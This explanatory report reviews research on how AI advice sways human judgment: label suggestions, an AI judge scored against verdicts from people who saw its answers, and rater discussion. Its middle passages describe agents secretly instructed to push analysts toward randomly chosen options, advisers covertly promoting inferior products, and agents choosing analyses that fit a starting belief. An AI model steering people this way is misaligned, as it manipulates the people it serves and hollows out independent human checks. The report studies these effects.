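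An explanation can still affect people who have already made a first decision. The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. A developer who used confidence as a sign of quality would have wrongly concluded that the explanation improved the students' accuracy.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering quiz questions also had initial answers before they consulted AI advisers, and under-reliance was the more common mistake. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt correct advice and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. But when a team's wrong answer matched one AI's answer, the team failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5% of the time. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of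 the time. Raters who decide first could similarly keep a wrong judgment if an AI-written explanation supports it, since the explanation would give them another reason to stop looking.

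## Suggestions on questions without a right answer

Researchers measure over-reliance by counting how often a team follows an aid's advice when that advice is wrong. They can do this for a quiz because it has an answer key. When a question has several reasonable answers, such as whether a friendly greeting improves a reply, they have no wrong advice to count, so they can't measure over-reliance.

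An experimenter can still measure influence by letting chance decide which answer the aid supports. Suppose two oven answers both give the right temperature, but A is plain and B opens with a greeting. For each rater, a coin flip determines which one an AI recommends. Then

influence = P(rater picks A, if the AI recommends A) − P(rater picks A, if the AI recommends B).

If these are 70% and 40%, the recommendation moved choices by 30 percentage points. The coin spreads raters who prefer plain answers about evenly over the two groups, so it doesn't matter how many there are. The difference doesn't show which group chose better, or include any effect the two recommendations share. If both mention the greeting and so make every rater care more about friendliness, B gains in both groups and the difference may not change. An unaided group would reveal that shift.

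### AI-suggested labels for conversations

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara compared aided and unaided people on a task of this kind. They hired 410 people online to label excerpts from community discussions by theme. In the main set, New York residents talked about local resources and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had written the 20 themes, which included the influence of family and friends and mistrust of vaccines. An excerpt could fit several themes or none, and in a pilot, people who labelled the same excerpts showed only low or medium agreement.

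In each condition, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts. A control group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, one as a list of suggested tags, one as the same list with a note that it came from AI, and one as highlights on the answer form. A theme counted as present if at least three of the five people chose it. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that people also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

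| People who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. They are narrow in the first row, so telling people the labels came from AI made little difference there. Unanimous agreement was highest, at 38%, when the labels were already highlighted on the form.

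Using the majority's choice as the final label can make such an effect larger. If five people each independently pick a theme with a probability of 45% without a suggestion and 70% with one, the chance that at least three pick it rises from 41% to 84%. A shift of 25 points in individual choices becomes a shift of 43 points in the final labels.

People with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, while unaided people took about 54. Some of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Aided people were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better.

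To test participants' understanding, Schroeder and colleagues gave each person two check questions mixed in with the others. People failed 11.6% of these checks, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers chose these questions because nearly everyone in the pilot agreed on the answers, so they can be used to identify people who didn't understand the task, but not to measure whether the suggestions made people better or worse at judging debatable cases.

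### A model graded against its own suggestions

Researchers often test a model by comparing its labels with people's. A common measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (labels in both sets) / (labels from the model + labels from people).

A score of 1 means the two sets of labels are identical. Averaged over the 20 themes, GPT-4 scored .47 against the unaided group's labels and .79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Only the human labels differed between the two comparisons. Llama 3.1, another language model, scored .44 against the unaided group's labels and .79 against those of a further group who had labelled the excerpts with Llama's suggestions.

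The theme "basing decisions on data" shows how this happens. A majority of unaided raters found it in 4 excerpts, and a majority of raters who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19. Suppose GPT-4 had applied the label to 20 excerpts, including every excerpt that either group found. Its F1 score would be 2 × 4 / (20 + 4), or .33, against the unaided labels and 2 × 19 / (20 + 19), or .97, against the aided ones. The actual scores were .36 and .81. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the residents, because data moved from their least common personal motive for decisions about vaccination to a tie for second most common.

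The higher score could be partly deserved. Someone who has to consider 20 themes for every excerpt can easily overlook one, and GPT-4's list may have reminded people of themes they would have missed. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better (.62) than either model's matched the unaided group's. Both models may have correctly labeled themes that people missed, but they may also have shared an interpretation that people didn't. Schroeder and colleagues suspect a difference in interpretation for "health education and support", where GPT-4 scored only .20 against unaided labels. A fairer test would compare the aided and unaided labels with a third set from people who know the community well and haven't seen any suggestions.

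An AI judge would likewise score higher against verdicts from people who had seen its answers, as the MT-Bench experiment suggested. Having people review the judge's answers may still be a sensible way to produce labels, as long as the developer scores the judge against verdicts from people who never saw them.

### An agent with a secret preference

People may have accepted GPT-4's labels because the labels were good. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), largely removed this explanation by choosing the AI's opinions with a coin flip. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what, to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

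The task concerned an advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it, and required a productivity increase of about 3% to 4%. Each analyst had to make four decisions to reach a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the researchers' diagram of the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
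|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Method | Compare farms after adjusting for their differences | Compare how farms changed over time |
| Farms to include | All members | Only farms using the service |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |

The coin determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it also had to leave the data intact and change its position if the data clearly contradicted that position.

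Analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, the figure would have been about 50%, even if nearly all of them preferred the same option, because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured. If analysts follow the agent on a fraction d of decisions and agree with it by luck on half of the rest, then d + (1 − d)/2 = 0.86, so the agent determined 72% of the choices, not 86%. The researchers report the same 72% effect when they subtract one group's choices from the other's.

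| Effect of the agent's preference | Percentage points | p |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four analytical decisions | +72 | < .001 |
| Abandoning a side the analyst had already taken | +53 | < .001 |
| Making a particular final recommendation | +17 | .069 |
| Recommending a policy that didn't fit the analyst's own estimate | +23 | .110 |

The researchers registered these four measures with a public archive, but 17 participants had already started by then, according to KIberblick. The two large effects are unlikely to depend on that. The second effect is especially informative because these analysts already had an opinion. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 60% of them switched when the agent disagreed. The 53-point effect implies that about 7% switched when it agreed.

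The agent's influence on the final recommendation was much weaker, and the last two results in the table could be due to chance. With 50 people making one recommendation each, the trial could also have missed a moderate effect. By that stage the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, so there was less for the agent to argue about.

However, the agent may already have shaped the recommendation through the earlier decisions. 新智元 reports that each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the threshold. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's four randomly chosen preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Rubric weights can decide a verdict in the same indirect way.

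### Whether following a good argument is bias

An analyst with no firm view on how to weight farms makes no obvious mistake by accepting a sound argument for one option. A colleague could have had the same influence. The agent also seems to have helped with the checkable parts of the job. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious errors of method or code in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. But only 11 people worked without it and, according to 新智元, they chose to, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits.

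The case for calling it bias is that most analysts would have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way. An argument for yield per hectare is a reason to choose that measure only if it outweighs the argument for yield per unit of cost. Analysts who had weighed both arguments would have made much the same choice whichever measure the agent preferred, but these analysts' choices mostly depended on which case the agent had made. By the standard of fit with reflection, an experimenter could test this by presenting the opposite case afterwards and counting how many analysts change their minds.

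It also matters whose judgment the analysts are supposed to supply, as it did in Coyne's division of raters into extensions of the designers, sources of evidence and authorities. Either option will do if the board just wants a competent analysis, but if it wants an independent human check on the AI, the check has largely failed, even though each choice is defensible.

It is harder to tell whether the agent changed what the analysts believed or only what they did. The same question arose about the scores displayed in the delivery game. When analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal its influence.

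These figures don't prove that the analysts were unaware of the influence. Experts who chose yield per hectare on their own would probably give some of the same reasons, because the number of good reasons is limited. The near-verbatim answers are therefore stronger evidence than the 77%. People justifying a choice also normally give their reason without saying who suggested it. Still, a manager who read only these explanations would have had little chance of noticing the agent's role.

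The coin flips also made the influence less harmful than it could be in practice, because they pushed analysts in different directions. A board that commissioned several analyses would have seen them disagree. A commercial model would probably favor the same option for every customer. If analysts would otherwise split evenly, it could lead about 86% of them to the same choice, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. The researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, according to IT之家.

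Choices like these can lead to opposite conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents opposing beliefs and had them analyse the same data to answer questions in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reported opposing results. They tended to try several analyses and choose a final one that fitted their starting belief.

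The researchers suggest that an agent should present the strongest case for both options, or ask for the user's view first. In the fact-checking experiments described earlier, showing both sides protected people from wrong answers but also took away the benefit of right ones. That loss doesn't arise when two answers are defensible, so the main drawback is the extra reading. Asking first looks less promising by itself, since most analysts who already had a view gave it up when the agent disagreed.

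Experimenters can measure harm as well as influence by deliberately making some options worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a trial by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about purchases or personal problems. Each decision had one good option and three inferior ones, such as a product that didn't exist. In purchase decisions, advisers secretly instructed to promote an inferior option raised preference for it by up to 38 percentage points, yet 87% and 79% of people called the two kinds of misleading adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

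### Research proposals before and after a discussion

People can also influence each other, and a benchmark called *TASTE* offers a way to check whether that influence improved their judgments. Baig, Joren and Benton created it to measure how well AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody knows which proposals are best, so they collected experts' preferences. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. An AI model had written the proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

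Four researchers judged the proposals for each question, first alone. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partner and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Baig and colleagues tested the quality of a researcher's preferences by comparing them with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

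Agreement with these held-out researchers is better evidence than agreement between partners, because partners can agree just because one gave in to the other. Suppose each researcher has a 60% chance of preferring the proposal that most of the field would prefer. Two who work separately then agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If they talk and one adopts the other's opinion, they always agree, but each still agrees with someone outside the pair only 52% of the time. If discussion instead corrects misreadings in every pair, so that everyone reaches 70%, agreement across pairs rises to 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

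Held-out agreement also has limits. The ten researchers came from two organizations and used the same scoring guide, so they may share tastes that others in the field don't. A shared aid can shift everyone's ratings in the same direction, so the held-out raters have to work without it for the test to show whether it helps. Those raters may overlook a flaw that the aid correctly pointed out, so the test can underrate a good aid.

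### What the confidence filter contributed

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and filtering for strong confidence together raised agreement with held-out researchers from 53% to 68%. Their breakdown shows that discussion alone did not have this effect.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Comparisons | Agreement after discussion | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
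| Weak | 56% | 123 | 46% | 114 |
| Medium | 49% | 171 | 42% | 174 |
| Strong | 59% | 76 | 68% | 65 |
| All | 53% | 370 | 49% | 353 |

Over all comparisons, agreement was slightly lower after discussion. Without any discussion, filtering for confidence would have raised it from 53% to 59%. After discussion, it reached 68%, but only among the preferences that researchers felt strongly about. Discussion may have improved those judgments. It may instead have mainly taught researchers which of their judgments deserved confidence, so that the reliable ones ended up in the "strong" group and the others dropped out. The lower agreement for weak and medium confidence would fit that explanation. The gap between 59% and 68% could also be chance, since each group had only 65 to 76 comparisons.

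The filter probably selected easier pairs as well. Under the simple model above, 53% agreement means that each researcher matches the field's preference about 62% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then agree with the held-out researchers on only 62% of pairs. To reach 68%, the held-out researchers must have done better than usual themselves, which is what one would expect if a confident judgment is a sign that one proposal is clearly better. (With so few comparisons, luck could also account for the extra six points.)

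Choosing easy pairs is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs labels that people can trust. Baig and colleagues went further and kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Agreement with held-out preferences was 77% on the 92 pairs that remained. But a developer who filtered training data this way would discard most of it and learn little about pairs with similar scores.

An analysis of the recorded discussions suggests how often more information could have helped. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Together these make up about a third of the disagreements, and an aid that pointed out the overlooked passage or paper could resolve many of them. Another 23% came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work in new settings,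 and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. An aid could inform the expectations with evidence about the technique, but recommending a set of weights would replace the researcher's own priorities.

The AI models that Baig and colleagues tested had a related problem with how they weighted criteria. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time, and the others were not clearly better than chance. The models usually saw the question each proposal was meant to answer, but were told not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. When both proposals came from the same question, the models' written justifications suggest that they relied on this anyway 42% of the time. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though this was measured on only 18 pairs.
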